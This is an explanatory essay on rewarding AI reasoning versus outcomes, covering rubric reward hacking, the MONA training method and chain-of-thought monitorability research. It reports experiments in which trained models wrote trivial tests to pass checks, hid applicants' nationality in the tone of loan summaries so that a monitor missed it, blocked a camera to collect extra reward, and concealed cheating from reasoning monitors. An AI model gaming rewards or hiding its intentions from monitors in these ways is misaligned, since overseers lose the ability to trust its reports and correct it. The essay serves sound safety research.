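With the weak grader, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off. The weak grader often gave credit to responses that met only half of a two-part criterion or only touched on the right topic. The strong grader made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

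The rubrics were incomplete, so a better grader did not solve the problem. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of questions when it followed the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

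Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting explains this result. About 90% of the weight rewarded responses for including something, and under 9% for being accurate or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, the final judges were also language models, and each setting had only one training run.

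*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that quality stopped tracking the rubric reward, and that the hacking began late in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers already use rubric rewards in healthcare, creative writing and research assistance, and that such hacking is still hard to detect from the training attempts.

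### Whether judged reasoning can compete

A developer who wants a model to write proofs can't rely on answer checks alone, so competitors can't skip grading the reasoning as an optional safety expense. The main alternative to a proof grader is formal checking, which is more trustworthy but requires every problem to be stated in a formal language. Both methods have produced top competition results, and both usually give the whole argument a single score. The success of proof grading is therefore evidence for judging reasoning, but weaker evidence that labeling every step separately is worth the cost.

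Proofs are also unusually easy to judge, because experts largely agree on what makes one valid and a single flaw is enough to reject it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) consider it an open question whether models that learn from step labels in mathematics can find errors in medicine or law. Testing this requires experts to mark the mistakes in long answers, which is slow and expensive.

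In medicine and science, the evidence so far is unfavourable. Judges rated responses worse overall after Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric training, even when the training used the better grader. More criteria that penalise errors might fix this, but they did not test that. None of these experiments cover the long-range planning that Ought had in mind.

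## Judging actions before their results are known

A grader can study a whole proof before anyone relies on it. A system that runs a business or an engineering project is harder to judge, because it sends emails, spends money and changes the situation its overseers will later assess. For such work, safety researchers proposed approval in foresight, in which overseers judge an action before its results are known. This form of process supervision has the strongest safety argument, but critics also expect it to cost the most. In small experiments it has prevented the tampering it was meant to stop, but they provide little evidence about its cost on long projects.

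### Karnofsky's proposal

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes details Karnofsky's version of the idea, which aims to prevent a gradual failure. In this failure, a system takes a slightly manipulative or power-seeking action that nobody notices, the action helps with the task, and training reinforces it. Over time, such actions become bolder and better hidden. The proposal doesn't try to prevent a sudden betrayal by a system that behaved well throughout training.

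One of Byrnes's examples is a system designing cheaper lidar, a laser sensor that cars use to measure distances. The system works in a cycle:

1. It thinks in isolation for a limited time. It can use a scratchpad and a stored copy of the internet, but it can't contact anyone or send data out.
2. It proposes an action that it can't carry out in isolation, such as emailing a supplier or running a command on a server.
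3. For a small fraction of proposals, the developer pauses the system while an overseer judges how reasonable the proposal looks, perhaps by comparing it with alternatives from the same system.
4. The training program uses that score to adjust only the thinking since the previous proposal.
5. A person or a simple script carries out the proposal, and the system starts thinking again.

Suppose the system sends a supplier a flattering email that gets him to reveal a rival's prices, and this helps the project. Ordinary RL would reward the email for that success. Under Karnofsky's proposal, the overseer scores the email before it goes out, and later scores don't change the thinking that produced it.

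Because the overseer judges only a sample of the actions, the labels could cost little if each judgement is quick.

Training would still reward proposed actions that look better than they are. Byrnes expects the system to attach increasingly elaborate explanations to them, and these to turn into subtle manipulation of the overseer. Karnofsky argues that this is unlikely to lead to a loss of control. Byrnes tentatively agrees and concludes that the proposal solves the gradual problem.

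He is less reassured about the goals such a system might develop. Predicting the future helps a system predict what an overseer will approve, so it might come to care about what happens after its next proposal. Hours of rewarded thinking would also make it better at planning. It could then behave well in every audit and still act on those goals in an unfamiliar situation.

### Why tampering stops paying

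A system tampers when it corrupts the source of its own feedback. The hypothetical assistant described by Uesato and colleagues did this by nudging its users' preferences. They argue that scoring each action separately removes the reward for such nudging, and the same argument applies to a more powerful system that might seize control of the process that grades it. In both cases the benefit of tampering comes from later rewards, which don't affect the score of the action that made them possible.

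A developer could instead keep rewarding outcomes and penalise tampering whenever someone finds it. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for tampering people can detect. It is hard to measure whether an assistant has changed its users' preferences, and a series of decisions can do harm even if each one looks harmless. The developer may fix the most noticeable cases and leave the incentive to tamper in place.

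Having an overseer judge actions before their results are known doesn't remove every bad incentive. Farquhar and colleagues used a diagram of which variables influence the reward to prove that the policy no longer gains by controlling later situations or later rewards. But it can still gain by controlling its current score, for instance by misleading the overseer about the action it is proposing.

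### The objective in MONA

Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which they released in January 2025 and published at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. In situation *s*<sub>i</sub>, ordinary RL favours the action *a* with the highest value of

*r*(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *a*) + E[*r*<sub>i+1</sub> + *r*<sub>i+2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>T</sub>]

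This is the reward for the action plus the expected sum of all later rewards up to the last step, *T*. Some versions give distant rewards less weight. MONA instead favours the action with the highest value of

*r*<sup>I</sup>(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *a*) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *a*)

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation ignores later rewards, but the overseer considers later consequences when giving approval. Training therefore encourages long-term plans only to the extent that the overseer can see why they would work.

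MONA requires only a small change to the training program, so that the program splits each attempt into single steps and treats each step as a complete episode. The main added expense is getting the approval.

### Credit for an easy test

In the experiment on writing tests and programs, a language model scored the policy's ten tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of those tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the program's reward.

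The table uses invented results for a problem about sorting a list, and leaves out some minor parts of the reward.

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests, after weighting | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Share of tests the program passes | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Length of the program | 150 characters | 50 characters |
| Reward for the program | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary RL | 0.49 | 0.99 |
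| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary RL makes easy tests more likely because they lead to a larger reward one step later. MONA gives both sets of tests the same credit, so it does not favour the easy ones. It still uses the second reward to train the policy to write programs that pass the tests.

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on 649 problems and held out 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They ran each method ten times with the same rewards.

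After about 500 training steps, the policy trained with ordinary RL typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, its test used an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA policy solved the same problem by calling Python's sorting function.

Ordinary RL earned more measured reward than MONA, but MONA did better on tests withheld from both policies. The researchers plotted these results without giving exact values. MONA's alignment tax was therefore positive for a developer who wanted high measured reward and negative for one who wanted working programs.

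### The performance MONA gave up

In the second experiment, a policy rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only the rewritten version. A language model penalised any reference to nationality in the rewritten version. In the artificial data used, the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing income with expenses gave the right decision 70% of the time.

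A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Without using nationality, the best possible accuracy was 70%, for an average score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored roughly that, and ordinary RL scored close to the maximum of 1. MONA was therefore nearly 30 percentage points less accurate, but ordinary RL's extra accuracy came entirely from using nationality, which the developer had forbidden.

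The policy trained with ordinary RL learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described English applicants more negatively, for example by pointing out that their credit history was missing, and then based its decisions on that tone. The monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else in the applications, this policy's reward fell sharply, while the MONA policy's reward barely changed.

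In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them. The results were much the same, probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality. The monitor's judgement therefore contributed little. The loan experiment is good evidence that cutting off later rewards removes an incentive, but weak evidence about how much a model can learn from an overseer's foresight.

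The third experiment tested foresight more directly. On a four-by-four grid, a policy was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the policy could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. This earned 2 points instead of 1, before a small penalty for each step. The researchers calculated MONA's approval from how valuable each situation would be to a policy that always behaved as intended.

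*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that the original researchers released. With ordinary RL, the policy cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the published result but don't independently replicate it, because they come from the original runs.

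MONA also worked on a policy that always cheated at the start of training, so its success didn't depend on the policy never discovering how to cheat. Training replaced the cheating with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach that behaviour from scratch.

In all three experiments, ordinary RL could get more reward by cheating, so the results don't show how much performance MONA would lose on useful tasks where the reward is sound. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a series of auctions in which two models could collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. Ordinary RL didn't learn to collude and settled on the same competitive bidding as MONA. The researchers suspected problems with the training setup and considered the experiment inconclusive.

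They also proved that, in principle, MONA need not reduce performance. If the approval equals the later reward expected from following the best possible policy, MONA finds a best policy. If it equals the later reward expected from following a human expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert in every situation. At each step, it chooses the best action assuming the expert will take over afterwards, which can produce a policy better than the expert's.

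Real overseers will often fall short of this. In its second game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, number 37, that top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would struggle to learn such a move, because overseers won't approve of a good move that baffles them.

### Byrnes's case for a very large tax

Byrnes compares a system trained this way to an employee who believes the world will end whenever she presses Send. She expects her boss to judge only whether the email looked like a good idea, so she doesn't care whether anyone receives it. Even lazy or corrupt employees care a little about what happens next, since they will see their boss again. This employee has a reason to move the project forward only when her boss can tell beforehand that an action will help. Byrnes sees three reasons why the boss often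 can't.

One problem is a lack of context, as in Byrnes's example of the question to a bolt supplier. He thinks such projects would go worse than if the overseer did the work herself, unless each audit nearly repeated much of the project.

Auditing only a sample of steps would no longer save effort if each audit required redoing much of the earlier work. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and the overseer audits ten at random. If each audit takes an hour, the total is ten hours. If each audit requires redoing half the work done up to that step, the average audit takes a quarter of the effort of the whole project, and all ten take two and a half times as much effort as the project itself.

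Requests for information create a further problem. In the lidar project, the system might report that it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses and propose buying a safety standard for $225. The purchase helps only if the system really is unsure. The overseer can't check this without some way of reading the system's internal state, and her own uncertainty is a poor guide because she and the system have different information. Training therefore favours requests that appear to fill a gap in the system's knowledge, whether or not they do.

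The third loss is good actions that people can't understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Byrnes accepts that longer audits with AI assistance would reduce this loss but doubts they would eliminate it.

He concedes that the tax might have been zero or negative in 2023, because he thinks the systems of the time were not very good at working things out or learning from their mistakes. His forecast is about future systems that learn mainly by RL, plan with a learned model of the world, and evaluate those plans with a "critic". He believes human brains learn in broadly this way. He warns that the conclusion may not apply to advanced AI built from language models, and worries that his objections might have good answers he hasn't found.

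The assumption matters most to his argument about context. A language model starts by imitating text from people who were pursuing goals, so it often proposes useful steps before anyone scores them. Farquhar and colleagues note that short-sighted training can produce coherent behaviour over long periods, just as training a model to predict the next word produces whole paragraphs. The overseer then has to preserve and improve a tendency to make progress, which is easier than creating one. But as training on approval continues, the policy may lose useful habits that the overseer can't distinguish from useless ones, so the objection becomes stronger.

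The theorem about matching an expert doesn't answer Byrnes's objection, because it assumes that the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from the current situation. Byrnes argues that an overseer who hasn't followed the project won't know enough to judge this.

### Giving the overseer more help

Uesato and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, writing that process-based methods will be competitive in general only if people understand the work better, with the help of AI, experts, training or better tools. An overseer can recognise a plan's merits without having produced it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend asking how useful an action will be if the AI continues the task, instead of whether it fits the overseer's own plan. This gives the policy more freedom but makes it somewhat less safe.

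A reader commenting on Farquhar and colleagues' summary of their work described a more elaborate arrangement. A human sees a problem, the reasoning so far and two possible next steps. AI debaters argue for each step, perhaps pointing out that an impressive one merely rephrases something from 50,000 tokens earlier. A judge model learns to imitate the human's choices, and its scores provide the approval. The human prefers several understandable steps to one large step that she can't follow, even if the large step is correct. This would make the reasoning longer, so better oversight would take more computing power.

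That arrangement remains a proposal. The programming experiment tested a simpler one, in which a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored tests written by a policy based on the same model. It shows that an AI overseer needn't be larger than the policy, at least for judging short tests. Each task had only two steps and so little context to miss that the experiment didn't test the problem of missing context.

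A more capable overseer can also make things worse. If a developer used a prediction market to approve loan summaries, traders might notice that the tone revealed nationality and predict a high reward. Approving summaries based on that forecast would reward the hidden code, even though no human overseer had understood or endorsed it.

### Learning from outcomes

An overseer who never learned from results would repeat the same mistakes. The overseer can learn from the results of earlier actions, but scoring an action by its own results brings back the AI system's incentive to manipulate those results.

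Farquhar and colleagues tested scoring by results in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which training no longer changed, and based the approval on that model's decision. No reward passed back to the summary from the policy's own later decision, but the policy quickly learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model. Nationality again determined the outcome. Short-sighted optimisation therefore doesn't prevent this behaviour if the approval depends on results.

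In the camera task, Heath tested an overseer that learned from past attempts. One classifier estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it would lead to cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the policy never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for MONA with perfect approval.

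This is the only direct measurement here of how performance falls when a learned overseer replaces a perfect one, and it probably exaggerates the loss. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and Heath ran most settings only once. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because a policy that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The overseer also learned from attempts that someone had already identified as cheating, whereas MONA is meant to prevent cheating that nobody can identify.

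A milder option is to let the overseer see an action's immediate effect. Rohin Shah, senior author on the MONA paper, suggested this for computer-use agents. For example, if an overseer wrongly approved a click on a restaurant's menu when the task was to book a table, she would see the menu open and approve going back. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested this on a computer-use task.

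### Longer steps

A developer can also make the overseer's job easier by letting the policy learn from rewards a few steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the camera task by varying the optimisation horizon, the number of steps the optimisation took into account. With perfect approval, one step was enough for the policy to do the task without cheating. When they added random errors to the approval, the policy needed a longer horizon to perform well, but with too long a horizon it learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without cheating.

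The safe range was wider when cheating was harder. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, blocking the camera took one, two or three of them, and the policy could safely look further ahead when more were needed. On a real task, the developer wouldn't know how many steps the easiest form of cheating takes, so they would have to choose a cautious limit and accept some loss of performance.

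Looking further ahead doesn't always improve performance, either. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a three-step problem in which a policy with a one-step horizon earns 91 points, while one with a two-step horizon takes a worse path and loses 91.

Another option is to let the policy do more work between audits. Shah suggested treating about 100 clicks as one action, so that the overseer judges a meaningful piece of work. But MONA does not prevent cheating within a single action. In the programming task, the policy sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected output without solving the problem. The researchers removed the advantage of doing this by penalising long programs. They advise choosing the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately.

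Byrnes considers the opposite change, limiting how much opaque thinking the system does before each proposal. If the system did very little of this thinking, he would stop worrying about hidden plots but would doubt that it could do much useful work. None of the experiments tested this trade-off, since they didn't vary how long a capable model could think before acting.

### Reserving the method for tasks that need it

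In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, and Shah later repeated this view. They preferred to improve monitoring first and to reserve MONA for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust a monitor to find them all.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate such a case with a system that learns to make money by sending ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A scanner detects the malicious code, and the developer penalizes the system in training when this happens. Ordinary RL might then teach the system to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would not reward the compression for its later success, and an overseer would have no reason to approve of it in advance. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most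 resistant bacteria alive.

A developer could limit the performance loss by using MONA only for some tasks. If MONA halved performance on a tenth of equally valuable tasks and the developer used ordinary RL for the rest, the average loss would be 5%. The loss might also be smaller than expected on tasks with distant or unreliable results, because ordinary RL has no good reward to learn from on those tasks either.

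Byrnes expects the tax to be highest on tasks that are long, hard to judge and full of accumulated context, which are also the tasks that most need approval in foresight. The camera task allowed up to 50 moves, but its grid was tiny and its overseer could calculate the value of every situation. The language-model experiments had only two steps. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested a language model on a project long enough for an overseer to lose track of it.

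## The case for leaving the reasoning unrewarded

In 2023 Anthropic expected process supervision to keep a system's steps understandable. By 2025 part of the safety field had come to nearly the opposite view, that developers should reward only the final answer because a chain of thought that nobody has graded may reveal more about what a model is doing.

### How grading can spoil the evidence

Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its reasoning and actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone, but only if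 the model writes down what it is doing.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that unrewarded reasoning may show things that training has taught a model to keep out of its answers. The position paper has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and several other organisations. Training pushes a chatbot's ordinary output to look helpful and harmless, so a harmless appearance is weak evidence of harmless intentions. When RL rewards only the final answer, it shapes the reasoning only through its effect on that answer.

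Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, while a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs always passes. A pass earns 1 point. In the last column, the developer also deducts half a point whenever the written reasoning mentions cheating. The numbers are invented.

| Behaviour | Average reward, tests only | Average reward with the deduction |
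|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and mentions it in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When reward depends only on the tests, open and concealed cheating are rewarded equally, so training does not favour concealment and a monitor can catch open cheating. Penalising open cheating lowers its reward below that of honest work, and may well reduce cheating at first. But concealed cheating still receives the highest reward, and training reinforces it once the policy finds it by chance. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that models can respond to such penalties by hiding their intentions while continuing to misbehave.

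Rewarding steps that look good creates a similar incentive, because a policy can earn a high score from a PRM with text it does not rely on to reach its answer. The danger is smaller in school mathematics, where a right answer usually needs sound working, and when a PRM only picks among finished solutions.

### How much unrewarded reasoning reveals

Readers questioned the argument of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* when the paper was announced on the forum LessWrong in July 2025. One objected that training puts almost no pressure on the reasoning to represent the model's thinking accurately, because the reasoning only has to be useful for the final answer.

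One of the paper's authors replied that training on answers doesn't reward grammatical reasoning either, yet reasoning models usually write grammatically. Another reader gave a counterexample from an OpenAI model's reasoning, which included the words "Where? Actually above? Actually the jar uses pattern". The author granted that pressure to keep reasoning short can destroy its grammar. Still, if some models reason grammatically without a reward for it, nobody can predict what reasoning will look like just from what the developer rewards. That is a fair answer to the objection, although the counterexample suggests that unrewarded grammar can easily disappear.

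The author put more weight on the argument that a language model has to use its text as working memory on hard enough tasks, because it can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next. A monitor could then see at least the main line of the reasoning, even if the model tended to hide it. The author would have thought monitoring worth studying even if developers trained the reasoning directly to look harmless, but would have been less optimistic about it.

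Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not fully protect it. Korbak and colleagues warn that the same network weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to give answers that look good can change the reasoning too. If human raters see the reasoning, their reactions to it can also influence a reward model that scores only answers.

The sceptical reader thought the paper understated this. Users could get Anthropic's Claude to reason in Spanish about an English question, or to reason towards a wrong answer on request, and neither behaviour would help a model trained only to give correct answers. Someone else suggested that these behaviours were left over from instruction training, which usually comes before RL on answers. DeepSeek's R1 was likely to reason for more than a minute even when asked to write "think" 20 times and nothing else, while a DeepSeek model without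 reasoning training complied easily.

The strongest evidence on the sceptic's side came later in the same thread, when a commenter pointed to new research. In that research, training a model not to mention cheating in its outputs also stopped it from mentioning cheating in its reasoning, but the model kept cheating.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of how well 13 reasoning models could shape their reasoning when asked to. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks included an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. The frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often mentioned the failure to comply, but the failure continued. Telling the models they were being monitored raised compliance slightly.

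As a small open model learned mathematics by RL, its compliance with instructions about how to write its reasoning fell more than tenfold. This fits the suggestion that RL on answers makes the reasoning less like ordinary output. However, following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a rough proxy for concealing a plan, and OpenAI's researchers did not know why compliance was so low or whether it would stay low.

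### Was process supervision ever the agreed choice?

In the same LessWrong discussion, one commenter quoted Anthropic's 2023 statement, DeepMind's 2022 paper and OpenAI's 2023 paper as signs that safety researchers had once agreed on prioritizing process-based RL. The commenter thought the most obvious reason it had lost support was that outcome-based RL seemed to work better, and saw little sense in advocating an uncompetitive method.

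The commenter added that outcome-based RL had not yet produced the opaque reasoning its critics feared. It was causing plenty of reward hacking, but this was fairly easy to see in the chain of thought as long as nobody trained against it.

Shah, who had worked on MONA, disagreed about the history. He recalled that many people at OpenAI had explicitly preferred outcome-based RL for safety because it kept optimisation pressure off the chain of thought, and that perhaps five to ten of Google DeepMind's thousands of employees had been keen on process-based RL for safety. He said he would be surprised if process-based RL had been central to Anthropic's thinking, but that he didn't know what had happened there.

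Shah doubted he would ever have opposed outcome-based RL on short tasks with checkable answers. He cared far more about long tasks whose results are hard to judge. He saw some signs that developers would use outcome rewards for long tasks too, but did not consider the question settled, since reasoning models were only about a year old. He still favoured process-based RL.

A third participant remembered, much as Shah did, that some safety researchers had tried to resist outcome-based RL but most had not. This participant thought both methods were worth exploring separately, opposed mixing them, and expected process-based RL to be uncompetitive.

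The invented programming task suggests a reason for the objection to mixing step and outcome rewards, which the comment doesn't explain. If the tests reward cheating and a second grader rewards respectable reasoning, the policy gets the most reward by cheating and hiding it with reasoning that looks respectable. Step rewards alone give it nothing for passing the tests by cheating, and it gets nothing for concealment when only outcomes are rewarded. Most of the successful experiments with step rewards in RL, including PRIME and VeriGate, combined them with an answer check, so this objection applies to the versions that have looked most competitive.

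These are recollections from an online discussion, and no participant offered records or a survey. They still weaken the claim that the field gave up a safer method because it cost too much, since some researchers had never thought the method was safer when applied to the chain of thought.

### Outcome rewards have their own dangers

In the invented example, leaving the reasoning unrewarded keeps cheating visible but does not discourage it. Cheating earns a reward of 1.0 and honest work earns 0.6, so rewarding only the answer teaches the model to cheat.

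In November 2026 Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he is concerned because training rewards models for scoring highly, which isn't the same as helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. His concern applies to any score a model can game, including a score for its steps, so it doesn't settle which kind of reward is safer.

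Reward hacking has also become harder to see than the LessWrong commenter found it in 2025. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss those cases, even if nobody had trained the model to hide them.

Heavy training on outcomes may make reasoning less readable, as R1-Zero's mixing of Chinese and English suggests. An OpenAI study from November 2026 found that RL can also make a model better at controlling what it writes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues found that both RL and training on text written by other models can have this effect. The small open model in OpenAI's March tests had become less able to control what it wrote after RL, so the effect of RL seems to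 depend on how developers train a model and what they train it on.

Much of the decline has little to do with rewards. The November study also found that models reason better without writing anything down when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes to the network's design. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the LessWrong user draganover (2026), collects further evidence of the link with text prediction. If that link is causal, a developer who never rewarded a model's reasoning would still lose some ability to monitor it.

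In AISI's tests, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. One test gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that would take about six. This matters for the argument from necessity, because a model that can do more work without writing it out has less need to write out a plan.

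OpenAI found the same in its own evaluations. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, as saying that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

Monitoring is still useful. In May 2026 AISI judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked well for the systems of the time, but identified more than twenty ways they could degrade.

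### What developers say they do

The clearest public statement is in OpenAI's March 2026 report, which refers to an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models, and lists such pressure as one way monitoring could fail. The company has a practical interest in keeping this commitment, because monitorable reasoning is an important part of its safety strategy, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But the commitment covers only direct pressure, not the indirect kind that Korbak and colleagues describe.

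The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, recommends a softer rule. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, "all else equal", to prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It also asks them to develop standard tests of monitorability and publish the results. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed the discussion of the subject that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun in their system cards. Such discussion is a weaker step than a promise not to train chains of thought in this way.

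DeepSeek rewarded R1's reasoning for consistent language and harmlessness. Other companies may feel pressure to do the same. A reader in the LessWrong discussion described a scenario in which models write more and more alarming things in their reasoning, a developer penalises those passages during training, and bad behaviour in use goes down. The developer gets better results and fewer embarrassing headlines, and learns only later, if at all, that some of the remaining misbehaviour is now hidden.

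The commenter who had called process-based RL uncompetitive expected a rule against training on the chain of thought to fail for the same reason, with developers ignoring it as soon as that became substantially useful. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, rather than asking them to follow a fixed rule. A company can then weigh any loss of monitorability against other benefits, but it can also decide that those benefits matter more.

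### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

A developer can also reward reasoning for being informative rather than for looking good. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If four answers seem equally likely beforehand and the reasoning leaves only one possible, it supplies two bits of information.

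The method needs no step labels and uses no monitor to judge the reasoning during training, so the policy has none to fool. Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them because it had been trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict.

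This is evidence against the claim that rewarding reasoning always makes it less revealing. It is weaker support for ordinary process supervision, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a step is sound or whether a person would approve of it. Reasoning that perfectly predicts an action can also give a false motive for it.

### A smaller gain to set against the tax

The alignment tax is justified only by a gain in safety, and that gain is smaller if the argument against rewarding the reasoning is right. Suppose a model trained on outcomes misbehaves in 100 of every 1,000 tasks, and a monitor reading its reasoning catches 80 of those cases, leaving 20 undetected. If step rewards halve the misbehaviour to 50 cases and the monitor still catches 80%, the undetected cases also fall by half, to 10.

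If step rewards also teach the model to write more acceptable reasoning, the monitor might catch only half of the 50 cases. Then 25 would go undetected, more than before, even though the developer has paid for labels and computing power. With these invented numbers, step rewards reduce undetected misbehaviour only if the monitor catches at least 60% of the remaining cases. Preventing misbehaviour that a monitor would have caught is still useful, particularly if the monitor would have flagged it too late.

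The comparison changes as monitoring weakens for other reasons. If better text prediction cuts the monitor's success with the outcome-trained model from 80% to 40%, the monitor misses 60 of that model's 100 cases. The step-trained model has only 50 cases in total, so step rewards would leave fewer undetected even if the monitor caught none of them. The safety case for unrewarded reasoning is therefore strongest while models still reveal their plans in text, and the evidence from late 2026 suggests that this advantage is shrinking. No experiment has measured both effects together in a frontier model, so the real numbers are unknown.

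For now, the argument favours outcome-based supervision, which is already cheaper for tasks with checkable answers. It is weaker against approval in foresight. An overseer using MONA can score a proposed email or purchase without scoring the reasoning that led to it, and DeepSeek's proof grader read only the finished proof. Both put some indirect pressure on the reasoning, as any reward on an output can. But they let a developer supervise a system's actions on the long, hard-to-judge tasks that Shah cared about most, while leaving the chain of thought ungraded for a monitor to read.
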